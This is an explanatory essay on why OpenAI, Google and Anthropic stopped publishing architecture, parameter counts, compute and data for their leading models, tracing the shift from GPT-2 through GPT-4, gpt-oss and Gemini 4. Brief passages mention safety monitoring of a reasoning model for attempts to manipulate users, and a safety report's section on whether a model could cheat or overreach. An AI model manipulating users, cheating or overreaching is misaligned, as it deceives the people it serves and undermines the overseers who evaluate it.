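# Why US frontier AI labs stopped publishing model details, in their own words

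## What counts as a model detail, and what did OpenAI hold back with GPT-2?

Frontier AI labs are companies that build AI systems among the most capable in the world. The leading US labs include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. AI researchers used to publish papers with enough detail for other groups to attempt the same work, and they often shared the finished system too. The leading labs have mostly stopped doing this for their best models. OpenAI made the change in two steps. In 2019 it withheld its language model GPT-2 but explained how it had built the model. When it let the public use a later model, GPT-4, in 2023, it declined to describe how it had built that one. Google and Anthropic also say little about how they make their leading models.

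### What a developer can publish

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its developer first chooses an architecture, which is the design of the network, including its type, layers and size. A training program then runs the network on a large amount of text and repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. The parameter count is the number of weights and the usual measure of a model's size. Training compute is the total amount of calculation used in training.

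Anyone with a model's weights and a big enough computer can run the model without asking its developer. They can also change what it does by training it further on text they choose, which is called fine-tuning. A model is open-weight if its developer posts the weights for anyone to download, whether or not the developer also publishes the data and training method. A developer can instead keep the weights on its own servers and let people send in requests, so that users see only the model's outputs. A rival can still copy some of the model's abilities by training a second model on those outputs, a technique known as distillation.

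Whether code counts as a model detail depends on what it does. Sampling code generates text from a finished model, so it is of little use without the model's weights. Training code is used to create the model.

"Model details" here means the architecture, parameter count, hardware, training compute, training data and training method. Developers usually publish these in a technical report, which is their own paper on a model and usually isn't peer reviewed by outsiders. Many also publish a model card or system card, which covers the model's uses, limits, test results and safety measures. Even a long card can contain hardly any model details.

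Someone who has only the description would have to collect the data, write the missing code and pay for the computing to get a working model. But they would know what worked, and could use that knowledge in their own next model or to check the developer's claims. So withholding the weights mainly stops people from running and altering a model beyond the developer's control, while withholding the details mainly stops them from copying or examining the method. A good reason for withholding one may be a poor reason for withholding the other.

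### What OpenAI said about openness before GPT-2

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit, with Elon Musk and Sam Altman as co-chairs. In its founding post, OpenAI (2015) said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work "as papers, blog posts, or code", share any patents with the world, and "freely collaborate with others across many institutions". It argued that a lab with no financial obligations could concentrate on doing good. The wording is looser than people tend to remember, since the post did not commit OpenAI to publishing everything and did not mention giving away trained models.

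Three weeks later, the founders were already discussing when to stop being open. On January 2, 2016, Demis Hassabis, who ran Google's rival lab DeepMind, emailed Musk to criticize interviews in which OpenAI's founders had praised open-sourcing AI. He wrote that openness was no "panacea" for the safety problem and that there were good arguments that the approach was "actually very dangerous". He linked to a Slate Star Codex essay, *Should AI Be Open?*, and asked for Musk's counter-arguments. The exchange later became a trial document. *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026), an issue of the newsletter Internal Tech Emails, which takes company emails from public records, reprints it under Hassabis's name.

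Musk forwarded the email to colleagues. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, summarized the essay's worry about a "hard takeoff", a sudden jump in an AI's abilities, without disputing it. If a hard takeoff is possible and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, a lab that open-sources everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build an unsafe one. Sutskever concluded that it would make sense to become less open as AI came closer. He said the "Open" in the company's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk answered "Yup".

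Sutskever added in parentheses that sharing everything was still the right strategy "in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes". OpenAI had publicly tied openness to benefiting humanity, but here Sutskever justified it as a way to hire, a reason a lab could expect to outgrow. OpenAI (2024) quoted the exchange in a post answering a lawsuit by Musk, to show that he had understood that "the mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI" (artificial general intelligence, AI that outperforms people at most valuable work). It ended the quotation just before the parenthetical remark about recruitment.

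Like the email, OpenAI's public statements anticipated less openness, but in milder terms. On an undated mission page, written when it had 60 full-time research and engineering staff, OpenAI said that it would "not keep information private for private benefit", but that in the long term it expected to create formal processes for keeping technologies private over safety concerns. In its 2018 Charter, a statement of its principles, OpenAI said that it then published most of its research, but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It expected sharing safety, policy and standards research to become more important as that happened.

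By 2018, OpenAI had announced that it planned to publish less. The only reasons it had given publicly were safety and security, and it had explicitly ruled out private benefit as a reason.

### What the 2026 trial added

Musk's lawsuit went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026, and openness was one of the disputed issues. Musk testified that he had meant OpenAI to be an open-source nonprofit, the opposite of Google, according to Reuters' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reports that his lawyer, Steven Molo, told the jury that OpenAI's leaders had failed to open-source their technology as the organization's founding charter required. Molo dated the break to 2023, after a $10 billion deal with Microsoft, Michigan Public (2026) reported.

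OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt replied that there was no record of any promise to Musk to "open-source everything", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). While cross-examining Musk, Savitt asked him about the "Yup" email and whether xAI, Musk's own AI company, had open-sourced the advanced versions of its model Grok. "No, but it will," Musk said, according to the live report *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*.

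KTVU's *Live updates*, a local television station's log of the trial, reports that the defense's closing argument addressed OpenAI's removal of the words "open source" from its certificate of incorporation, which the log dates to 2022. The reason given was to avoid speeding up competitors. OpenAI's early public statements contain no competitive reason like this one. However, the log is a reporter's paraphrase and leaves unclear whether the words were Altman's or his lawyer's, so it is weak evidence.

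On May 18 the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims, so the court never decided who was right about openness. Musk said he would appeal.

### GPT-2 in February 2019

GPT-2 was the first real test of the Charter's forecast. OpenAI announced the model on February 14, 2019, in *Better language models and their implications*. GPT-2 could continue almost any passage of text for a page or more, and no earlier system had written so fluently on so many subjects. Even on topics that were common in its training data, though, it produced a reasonable sample only about half the time, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

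OpenAI described the model in some detail, in the post and in a technical paper. GPT-2 was a transformer (the network design most later language models also use) with 1.5 billion parameters. It was trained to predict the next word in 40 GB of text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI explained that it chose pages from links posted on the forum site Reddit that had earned at least three "karma", a score based on other users' votes, which it took as a rough sign that somebody had found the page worth reading. It also said that GPT-2 was a direct scale-up of the earlier GPT, with more than ten times the parameters and more than ten times the data.

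OpenAI held back the dataset itself, the training code and the weights of the full model. It released sampling code and a much smaller version of the model instead. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, could not find the scale of the training run in the post or paper, so he had to estimate it.

OpenAI's stated reasons all concerned misuse. People could use such a model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, flood social media with abusive or faked posts, and automate spam and phishing. The worry was mostly about volume, since people could already do all of this by hand.

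OpenAI described its decision to withhold the model as an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce and open-source the work, but believed that withholding the model would limit how many organizations could do so at first and give the field time to talk. It also quoted its Charter's line about reduced publishing and suggested that this decision might be the start of that reduction. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, were among the announcement's seven authors.

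### Nine months of releases

In May 2019 OpenAI called its approach "staged release", in which a developer releases a family of models over time, from smallest to largest, and studies misuse between releases. OpenAI also gave selected outside researchers early access to the larger versions. It released the four models as follows. The scores are from a survey by Cornell University researchers, who asked people how credible they found text from the three larger models.

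| Model size (parameters) | Public release in 2019 | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | February | – |
| 355 million | May | 6.07 |
| 774 million | August | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | November | 6.91 |

With the May release, OpenAI published a large set of sample outputs from all four models, so that others could build detectors, and part of the training text it had withheld in February. By then, OpenAI judged that many groups could already train a model as capable as the 355-million-parameter model.

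In August OpenAI reported that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though none had yet publicly released a full-size model. The chip company Nvidia had meanwhile trained a GPT-2 model with 8.3 billion parameters. But in an earlier Cornell study, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. OpenAI said that results like this made it more cautious about release.

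In November OpenAI released the full model anyway, with its weights. It argued that the step from 6.72 to 6.91 was small, so the largest model added little to what was already public. It had also built a detector that recognized the full model's text about 95% of the time, and had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

The credibility argument seems sound, and it calls the earlier delay into question, because much of the persuasive power that OpenAI had worried about in February was available to anyone from May, and nearly all of it from August. OpenAI conceded in November that 95% accuracy was too low for a detector to work alone. In August it had said that a working detector would probably need to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time, because platforms handle so much text that even a small error rate would produce many false accusations.

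*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the whole release process, gives the fullest account of misuse. The team monitored public forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, mostly after the first burst of press coverage, but no sign that they had the skill or the plans to do it. The discussion had died down by mid-May. State-backed groups and sophisticated criminals do not plan on public forums, and the report says the monitoring could not rule them out. Research partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that misuse was possible by fine-tuning GPT-2 on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist material and getting it to produce propaganda for each ideology.

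### The case for release

Many academics in the field disliked the February decision, and some called it a publicity stunt. Howard (2019) made a more careful argument a day after the announcement, in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, starting with the cost of training such a model. The earlier GPT had taken a month to train on eight graphics processors. GPT-2 had ten times the parameters, which suggested eighty processors for a month. Renting them would have cost about $50,000 at the time, or perhaps $100,000 with trial and error. A group willing to wait ten months could instead buy its own machines for around $20,000.

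Howard thought withholding the weights would give everyone at least a couple of months to prepare, which he welcomed. But it would also keep the model from people who could not spend $100,000, and in his view those were the wrong people to exclude. He most feared a foreign government trying to swing an election, for which the cost was trivial. The people who would have to defend against such a campaign needed the same tools to recognize its output, and there were far more of them among the small organizations that the decision shut out.

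Even so, Howard wrote "Frankly, I don't know" about whether OpenAI should have released the model. Computer security researchers warn those at risk before publishing a flaw, and he was reluctant to encourage AI researchers to do otherwise.

OpenAI answered that the delay had allowed time for study. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that the nine months between the first and last releases had let them weigh risks and benefits as the models grew, and had given the public time to become a little less trusting of text. Some of this clearly happened, since the Cornell and Middlebury work and the detector all came before the full release. The detector also partly weakens Howard's point about defenders. OpenAI built it on RoBERTa, a different model that was already public, and found that this worked better than building one on a version of GPT-2 of similar size. A defender could therefore do much of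 the work without the full weights, using samples of GPT-2's output that OpenAI had been giving out since May.

OpenAI did, however, end up close to Howard on who was kept out. Its report concludes that staged release mainly affects attackers of low and middling skill, whom its own monitoring had found unable to do much. By November, the 774-million-parameter version had been public for about three months, with nearly the same credibility score as the full model, and OpenAI had still seen no real misuse. That weakens the objection that these attackers were harmless partly because they lacked the model. Howard's estimate of the cost also held up fairly well, given how many groups, including students, had repeated the work within six months. One student at the Technical University of Munich planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to researchers. A group at Brown University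 published theirs, partly to show that it could be done.

The students could do this because OpenAI had told them how. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy for GPT-2, since OpenAI had already described the model and released a smaller one, and a motivated group could replicate the rest. A lab could conclude from this that there is not much point in guarding the weights for long once the description is public, which is roughly what OpenAI concluded in November 2019. It could also decide not to publish the description next time.

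## Why did OpenAI decline to describe GPT-4, and what did Sutskever say was wrong?

OpenAI described its next model, GPT-3, more fully than it had GPT-2. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) sets out how the team built the model, which had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. One table gives the number of layers, their width and the training settings for GPT-3 and seven smaller versions. Another lists five sources of training text, with the size of each and its share of the training mix. About 60% of the mix came from a filtered version of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and 22% from an expanded version of the Reddit-based collection used for GPT-2. The rest came from Wikipedia and two collections of books. The paper also names the chips used (V100s, in a cluster that Microsoft provided) and charts the training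 compute.

They also admitted that they had tried to remove standard test questions from the training data, but a bug left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much.

Even so, Brown and colleagues described the book collections only as "internet-based books corpora" and did not say which books were in them. OpenAI also withheld GPT-3's weights, much as it had at first with GPT-2, and offered the model as an online service.

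### What OpenAI left out of the GPT-4 report

OpenAI announced GPT-4 on March 14, 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is 98 pages long, including its appendices and system card, but covers the basics of how OpenAI made the model in two sentences. GPT-4 was a "Transformer-style" model trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), using publicly available data and data licensed from others. OpenAI then fine-tuned it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training pushes it towards the kind they prefer.

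OpenAI said it was withholding further details of GPT-4's architecture (including model size), hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method. It cited "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

| | GPT-2 (2019) | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Transformer, described | Transformer, with layers and width | "Transformer-style" |
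| Parameter count | 1.5 billion | 175 billion | Withheld |
| Hardware | Not stated | V100 chips | Withheld |
| Training compute | Not stated | Charted | Withheld |
| Training data | 40 GB from 8 million web pages, with the rule for choosing them | Five sources, with sizes and proportions | Public and licensed data, no details |
| Training method | Next-word prediction; training code withheld | Next-word prediction, with training settings | Next-word prediction, then human feedback, no details |
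| Weights | Released in stages | Withheld | Withheld |

The secrecy affected even the results that OpenAI was keen to show. It had predicted how well GPT-4 would do before training finished, by fitting a curve to much smaller models:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is training compute, L is the model's prediction error (its "loss"), and c is the error that would remain however much compute OpenAI used. The smaller models had used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the prediction was accurate. But OpenAI's chart showed compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers could see that the method had worked but not how much compute GPT-4 had used.

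OpenAI added that it planned to give further technical details to outside parties who could help it weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of transparency. It didn't name these parties or set a date in that passage.

Safety was a familiar reason by then, from OpenAI's 2018 Charter, but competition was new. It was in tension with OpenAI's old mission page, which had promised not to keep information private for private benefit. OpenAI could have tried to reconcile the two by arguing that slowing its rivals made the world safer. Sutskever, by then the company's chief scientist, gave two interviews that were published the day after the announcement, and he doesn't make that argument in either article.

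### How Sutskever ranked the reasons

Sutskever told James Vincent of The Verge, in *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research* (2023), that both reasons, competition and safety, were "self evident". GPT-4 had taken "pretty much all of OpenAI working together for a very long time", and many companies wanted to do the same thing. He saw the change as a sign that the field was maturing. Safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", but he expected it to become more so because the models were getting more powerful and at some point it would be quite easy to do great harm with them.

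In *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe...'* (Kahn, 2023), Sutskever similarly told Fortune that OpenAI was secretive primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment", and that it did not want commercial rivals to replicate its work quickly. He again expected safety to become a reason for limiting information as the models improved. OpenAI's report had listed the two reasons side by side and applied both to "models like GPT-4", but Sutskever described safety mostly as a future reason. The two interviews suggest that safety was not the main reason OpenAI withheld GPT-4's details in 2023.

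In conversation, Sutskever and two colleagues were willing to discuss general techniques, but not the size of the model, the exact data or the number of chips. When Kahn asked how OpenAI had made GPT-4 less prone to inventing facts, Sutskever answered, "We just teach it not to hallucinate." His colleagues gave more detail. Jakub Pachocki credited the model's greater size and larger amount of training data. Ryan Lowe said that OpenAI had spent about six months fine-tuning the model, partly on feedback from ChatGPT users and on conversations that GPT-4 itself had generated.

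Vincent asked Sutskever whether legal liability was one reason for keeping the training data secret, since much of the text that developers collect from the web is probably under copyright. "My view of this is that training data is technology," Sutskever said, and OpenAI withheld it for "pretty much the same reason" as the number of parameters. That position is coherent, because choosing and cleaning data is skilled work that a rival would like to copy, but it doesn't rule out a legal motive as well. Vincent also asked whether OpenAI could state definitively that the training data contained no pirated material, and Sutskever did not reply.

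### "We were wrong"

When Vincent asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing its research, Sutskever said, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He said that if you believe AGI is going to be "extremely, unbelievably potent", "then it just does not make ...". He expected this to be completely obvious to everyone within a few years.

Vincent had asked about sharing research, but Sutskever's argument was about open-sourcing AI, which normally means giving other people the working system. OpenAI had published GPT-3's parameter count without letting outsiders download the model, and it could have done the same with GPT-4. So even if Sutskever was right about very powerful AI, his argument mostly supports keeping the weights private, which OpenAI was already doing.

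Sutskever's safety argument also justifies withholding a description of the model only if a description helps other people build the same thing. This is plausible, given that students had rebuilt GPT-2 from what OpenAI published. But Sutskever had also just said that GPT-4 was very hard to develop, and that safety wasn't yet the main concern. His safety argument explains why OpenAI had stopped regarding openness as the goal, and why it might not go back to publishing even if competition eased. It doesn't explain why GPT-4's size had to be secret in March 2023, which his answer about competition explains better.

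The remark also makes it sound as if Sutskever had changed his mind more than he could have. In his January 2016 email, he already expected OpenAI to stop sharing the science one day, and defended sharing it in the meantime because it helped with recruitment. On that view, OpenAI was not wrong to publish GPT-2 and GPT-3, but publishing had since stopped making sense. "We were wrong" better describes what OpenAI had told the public in 2015. The email comes closer to answering Vincent's question than the interview does, because it covers the science as well as the finished AI.

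Sutskever explained his view more fully in a talk the following month, transcribed in Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI* (2023). He first argued for open source, saying it prevents "concentration of power in the hands of those who are building the AI". He then gave two arguments against it. The first was near-term commercial incentives, which he thought too obvious to dwell on. The second was longer-term and concerned capability. He gave the example of an AI that could set up a biological research laboratory by itself, doing the paperwork, renting the space, hiring technicians and collecting the results. He thought open-sourcing was "a great thing" for less capable models but would become "obviously irresponsible" at some level of capability, though he allowed that people could debate where that level was.

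The host, Ravi Belani, then asked whether that reasoning had driven OpenAI's decision to become closed, or whether the company had needed money from Microsoft and others. Sutskever said capabilities were not yet high enough for safety to be the reason. "Right now, it is indeed the competitive phase," he said, adding that the safety phase would come later.

He then explained that OpenAI needed investors because large neural networks require a great deal of computing, and it is harder to persuade people to donate money than to invest it. OpenAI had therefore set up a "capped profit" company, with a limited obligation to its investors. He did not connect this to the secrecy about GPT-4, but a company that has to pay investors back has much more reason to guard what it learned with their money than a lab funded by donations does.

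### The objections

Vincent found that most early reactions to the secrecy were negative. Ben Schmidt, a vice president at the data company Nomic AI, objected mainly to the missing information about training data. He said people need to know what assumptions are built into a model to judge where it won't work, and that he would not trust a self-driving car trained without any exposure to snow.

Sutskever explained OpenAI's secrecy about the data by saying that the data was technology, but this does not address Schmidt's problem. Testing solves part of it. A tester can discover that a car handles snow badly without seeing its training records, but only if the tester thinks to try snow. Other checks require the data, such as finding out whether a model saw the test questions during training. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had seen a minority of the questions in its exams, so it also ran each exam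 without those questions and published the lower of the two scores. It also found that parts of BIG-bench, a public collection of tests, had accidentally been included in the training data, and it left those results out. These precautions were sensible, but outsiders had no way to verify them without the data.

William Falcon, the chief executive of Lightning AI, accepted the business case and told VentureBeat that OpenAI had "every right to do that as a company", but he worried about the precedent. He was sure the model would go wrong, and he asked how outside researchers were supposed to suggest a fix when it did. Sutskever granted that there was "merit" in the idea that openness helps people develop safeguards, and said it would be good if more people studied the models. OpenAI had given some academic and research institutions access to its systems for this reason.

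That partly answers Falcon's point. Researchers with access to a model can find faults and measure how often they occur. But to trace a fault to the data or the training method, they need to know what those were, and OpenAI was offering access to the system without a description of it.

Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought OpenAI had good reasons to withhold details, but she worried about the centralization of power and about who was making the decision. "It shouldn't be up to individual companies," she told Vincent. She wanted agreed rules on what to publish and a larger role for independent third parties in judging the risks.

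OpenAI did not disagree with much of this. It said in the GPT-4 report that it was committed to independent auditing, and Sutskever, speaking at Stanford, named concentrated power as the reason for wanting open AI. But in OpenAI's plan, outside parties would advise and the company would make the decision. I find Whittlestone's objection the hardest of the three to answer, because it holds even if OpenAI made the right decision.

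### OpenAI's position since 2024

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that worked through a problem in a long written "chain of thought" before answering, but showed users only a summary of that reasoning. OpenAI explained in *Learning to Reason with LLMs* that it wanted to be able to monitor the raw reasoning for signs of trouble, such as attempts to manipulate the user. This meant it could not train the model to make its reasoning presentable, and it did not want to show users unpolished reasoning. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage. A rival could use the raw reasoning to train its own model, a practice called distillation. A chain of thought is an output, not a model detail, but OpenAI was again giving both safety and competition as reasons for withholding information.

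Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with R1, a strong reasoning model that it presented as open source. On January 31, 2025, Altman answered a question on Reddit about whether he would consider publishing OpenAI's research. He said he was in favor, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is 'on the wrong side of history'* (2025), a report from the news agency AFP. "I personally think we have been on the wrong side of history here," he wrote, adding that OpenAI needed "a different open source strategy".

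Sutskever, who had since left the company, had expected everyone to believe almost the opposite by about then. But Altman said that not everyone at OpenAI shared his view and that it was "not our current highest priority". Like Sutskever, he answered a question about research by talking about open source.

In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight reasoning models, which anyone could download. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) is much more informative than the GPT-4 report. The larger model has 116.8 billion parameters in 36 layers. It is a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network at a time, so only about 5.1 billion parameters are active for each token. Training it took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, or about three months on a thousand of them. Users can also read the models' full chain of thought.

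OpenAI gave up little by publishing much of this, since anyone with the weights can count the parameters and work out the architecture, and anyone running the model can read everything it writes. The training time was a real disclosure, because it can't be worked out from the weights. On data, OpenAI said only that it had used "trillions of tokens" of text, with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge, and had filtered out harmful material, especially on biological weapons. It did not publish a table of sources like GPT-3's. It said the later stage of training used techniques similar to those behind its model o3, but did not describe them.

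With gpt-oss, OpenAI released the weights but withheld much of how it trained the models, the reverse of what it had done with GPT-2 in February 2019. It still treated the weights as the more dangerous part, noting that it could not recall them after release. To test how far an attacker could get, it fine-tuned the larger model for biological, chemical and cyber misuse. The fine-tuned model stayed below OpenAI's threshold for "High" capability, and on most of the biological tests at least one existing open model already came close to matching it. The larger model was also only about as good as o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, so the company was not releasing its best work.

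OpenAI has not extended this openness to its leading models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes in detail the model's hacking ability, its resistance to misuse and how well the company can monitor it. The "Model Data and Training" section is three short paragraphs long. It mentions "diverse datasets", filtering to reduce personal information, and reinforcement learning that teaches the model to reason before it answers. It gives no parameter count, training compute or hardware, and no reason for leaving them out.

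OpenAI disclosed more about its data in a form that European Union law requires, the *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The company ticked the top range for every type of data it used: more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. That is at least 20 times as much text as GPT-3's five sources held. The sources include web pages collected by OpenAI's own crawler, material from partners, conversations with users of ChatGPT and Codex (its coding tool) who had not opted out, and text generated by earlier models such as GPT-5.6. OpenAI said it had filtered out websites known for persistent copyright infringement, guided by a US government list of piracy markets. The form partly answers the question Sutskever left unanswered in 2023, though for a different model.

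The form still contains much less detail than the GPT-3 paper. OpenAI named only Common Crawl when asked to list the large public datasets it had used. When asked to summarize the most relevant domain names it had crawled, it gave categories such as "legal and government resources" and named no sites. It gave no proportions for the different sources.

OpenAI said that these disclosures also apply to later releases in the model's lifecycle, but the form does not mention GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in November. The headings in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* cover professional work, computer use, coding, cybersecurity, safety and pricing, but none covers how the company built the models. OpenAI did report stronger protections against copying through unauthorized distillation, as Mowshowitz noted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), a commentary on the system card.

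## What do Google and Anthropic leave out, and what reasons do they give?

Google took thirteen months to make the same change as OpenAI. In April 2022 it described its best language model in more detail than OpenAI had described GPT-3, but by May 2023 it was withholding the size and architecture of the successor. Anthropic had disclosed less to begin with. Its early research papers gave the sizes of its experimental models, up to 52 billion parameters, but it did not publish a parameter count for Claude, the model it began selling in 2023.

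### From PaLM to PaLM 2

Narang and Chowdhery (2022) announced Google's 2022 model, PaLM, in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, whose full title includes the model's 540 billion parameters. Google's paper on PaLM gave the number of layers and their width, the 780 billion tokens of training text, and the share of text from each kind of source, half of it social media conversations. The paper also gave the training compute and the hardware, 6,144 of Google's own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs).

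Google released PaLM 2 in May 2023, two months after GPT-4. Google wrote in its technical report that the largest PaLM 2 model was significantly smaller than PaLM but took more compute to train. It said it was withholding further details of size and architecture, but gave no reason in the report. It listed kinds of training data, such as web documents, books and code, but not the amounts.

CNBC's *Google's newest A.I. model uses nearly five times more text data* (2023) reported the main numbers within a week anyway, drawing on internal documents its reporter had seen.

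| | PaLM, as published | PaLM 2, as published | PaLM 2, from internal documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 540 billion | Withheld, but fewer than PaLM | 340 billion |
| Training text | 780 billion tokens | Withheld | 3.6 trillion tokens |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.4 | Not calculable | 10.6 |

These two figures give away a third. A common rule of thumb for models of this type is

C ≈ 6ND

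where C is the training compute in arithmetic operations, N is the parameter count and D is the number of training tokens. PaLM comes out at about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations and PaLM 2 at about 7.3 × 10²⁴, nearly three times as many. So a lab that wants to hide its compute has to hide either the size of the model or the amount of data as well.

CNBC's figures would have given a competitor useful information about how much Google was willing to spend and how closely it followed its own research, but they would not have shown a new method. Google credited PaLM 2's efficiency partly to a "new technique" called "compute-optimal scaling", which means choosing the model's size and the amount of training text to get the best result from a fixed amount of compute. But DeepMind, which Google owns, had published its work on this in March 2022 and recommended about 20 tokens per parameter. PaLM 2 was much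 closer to that ratio than PaLM, which was far below it. The architecture and choice of data, which the figures did not reveal, might have been worth more to a competitor.

CNBC reported that Google gave the same reason for the secrecy as OpenAI, "the competitive nature of the business." The phrase is the reporter's paraphrase of what both companies had said, and a Google spokesperson declined to comment on the article. The explanation is believable, since Google was trying to catch up with ChatGPT at the time, but it is much less detailed than Sutskever's in his two interviews. Some people inside Google objected to the secrecy. El Mahdi El Mhamdi, a senior scientist at Google Research, had resigned that February over what he saw as a lack of transparency.

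### What Google publishes about Gemini

Google replaced PaLM 2 with Gemini in December 2023. In its first Gemini report, Google said the models were transformers trained on TPUs with text, images, audio and video. It gave parameter counts for the two smallest models, 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion, but not for the two larger ones, Pro and Ultra, which ran on Google's servers. The two smallest models were built to run on phones, where a determined owner might have been able to work out their size anyway.

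Google disclosed a little more in its February 2024 report on Gemini 1.5, where it said the model was a mixture of experts, the design OpenAI later used for gpt-oss. OpenAI had not disclosed even that about GPT-4. But "mixture of experts" covers a broad family of designs, and the term does not specify how many experts there are, how large they are, or how the network chooses between them.

Google's model cards have standard headings for architecture, training dataset, data processing and hardware, but the entries can contain very little information. In the card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash*, the data processing entry lists removing duplicates, "safety filtering" and "quality filtering", but not what the filters removed. The hardware entry names TPUs and gives a fairly long account of why they are good for training large models. This would apply to almost any model Google has trained,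 and it omits the number of chips and how long they ran, which a reader would need to estimate the training compute.

Some model cards refer readers to another model's card. In the card for Gemini Robotics-ER 2, a model for controlling robots, Google DeepMind (2026) named Gemini 3.5 Flash as the base model and referred readers to that model's card for details of the architecture and data. It added that it had trained the robotics model on extra data about physical tasks.

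Google has presented its more recent model cards as an improvement. In the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), Google DeepMind wrote that it was including "more essential information" than in earlier cards, and that it hoped more information about the training dataset, distribution and intended uses would help developers build responsibly. Ben Schmidt gave nearly the same reason for disclosing data when he criticized OpenAI over GPT-4, arguing that people who build on a model need to know what went into it. Google did not explain why the same reasoning doesn't apply to the amounts and sources of that data.

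In October 2026, Google issued a model card for Gemini 4, its current generation, and a separate safety report, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In the safety report, "Model Training" starts on page 8, in a chapter on safety measures, and the next topic starts on page 9. Google then devotes about 12 pages to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, 7 to cyberattacks, 15 to harmful manipulation and about 30 to loss of control, where it considers whether the model could cheat, overreach or speed up AI research. None of the headings in the first 90 pages concerns the model's size, architecture, hardware or training compute.

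| Model detail | Google's PaLM paper (2022) | Headings in Google's Gemini 4 safety report (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Layers and width | None |
| Parameter count | 540 billion | None |
| Hardware | 6,144 TPUs | None |
| Training compute | Stated | None |
| Training data | Amount, with the share from each kind of source | None |
| Training method | Described | About a page on training, as a safety measure |

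Most of these items don't naturally belong in a safety report, so their absence from its headings is weaker evidence than their absence from PaLM 2's technical report. The safety report does show where Google's effort now goes. It is Google's longest document on Gemini 4 and covers what could go wrong with the model, whereas the PaLM paper was mostly about how to build a large model and what it could do.

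Google also releases a family of open-weight models, Gemma, which Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page describes as "lightweight". As OpenAI did with gpt-oss, Google gives away smaller models but withholds the weights and most details of its leading ones.

### The late documents for Gemini 2.5

In 2025 Google drew criticism for releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. It released the model on March 25 and opened it to free accounts within days, but did not publish the card until mid-April. A Google product director told the news site TechCrunch that the company considered the release "experimental" and would publish documentation when the model was generally available.

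The delay mattered because Google and other companies had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to assess the risks of their frontier models and to be open about how they did so, including whether outside bodies such as governments took part. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking that commitment, Time reported. They argued that the model's experimental label did not excuse the missing report, because the public could already use the model. Google replied that it was meeting its public commitments and that Gemini 2.5 had gone through safety checks, including testing by the British government's AI Security Institute.

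In its reply, Google addressed whether the tests had happened, but the lawmakers were also complaining about when the public could read the results. They seem to have been right about the timing, because a label the company chooses is a poor test of when its duty to report begins, and a safety report is most useful before millions of people are using the model. In Google's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached any of the company's danger thresholds, so publishing the results earlier would have revealed little.

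Neither the lawmakers' complaint nor Google's answer concerned architecture or parameter counts. Google could have published the safety results on launch day and still kept every model detail secret. It seems to have published more promptly since then. It dated the Gemini 3 Pro model card November 18, 2025, the day it launched the model.

### Google's rules on research papers

A company's research papers can also reveal its methods to competitors. This was a particular risk for Google, whose researchers published the transformer in 2017. OpenAI then built GPT on it.

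Demis Hassabis, who had told Musk in 2016 that openness could be dangerous, gave the clearest on-the-record statement. In an interview that Time published in January 2023, he said that AI labs might have to become less open about their findings. He was concerned about free riders, including nation states, who read other people's research and contributed nothing. His complaint was about both fairness and security. He was speaking two months before OpenAI announced GPT-4, so Google was not simply copying OpenAI's policy.

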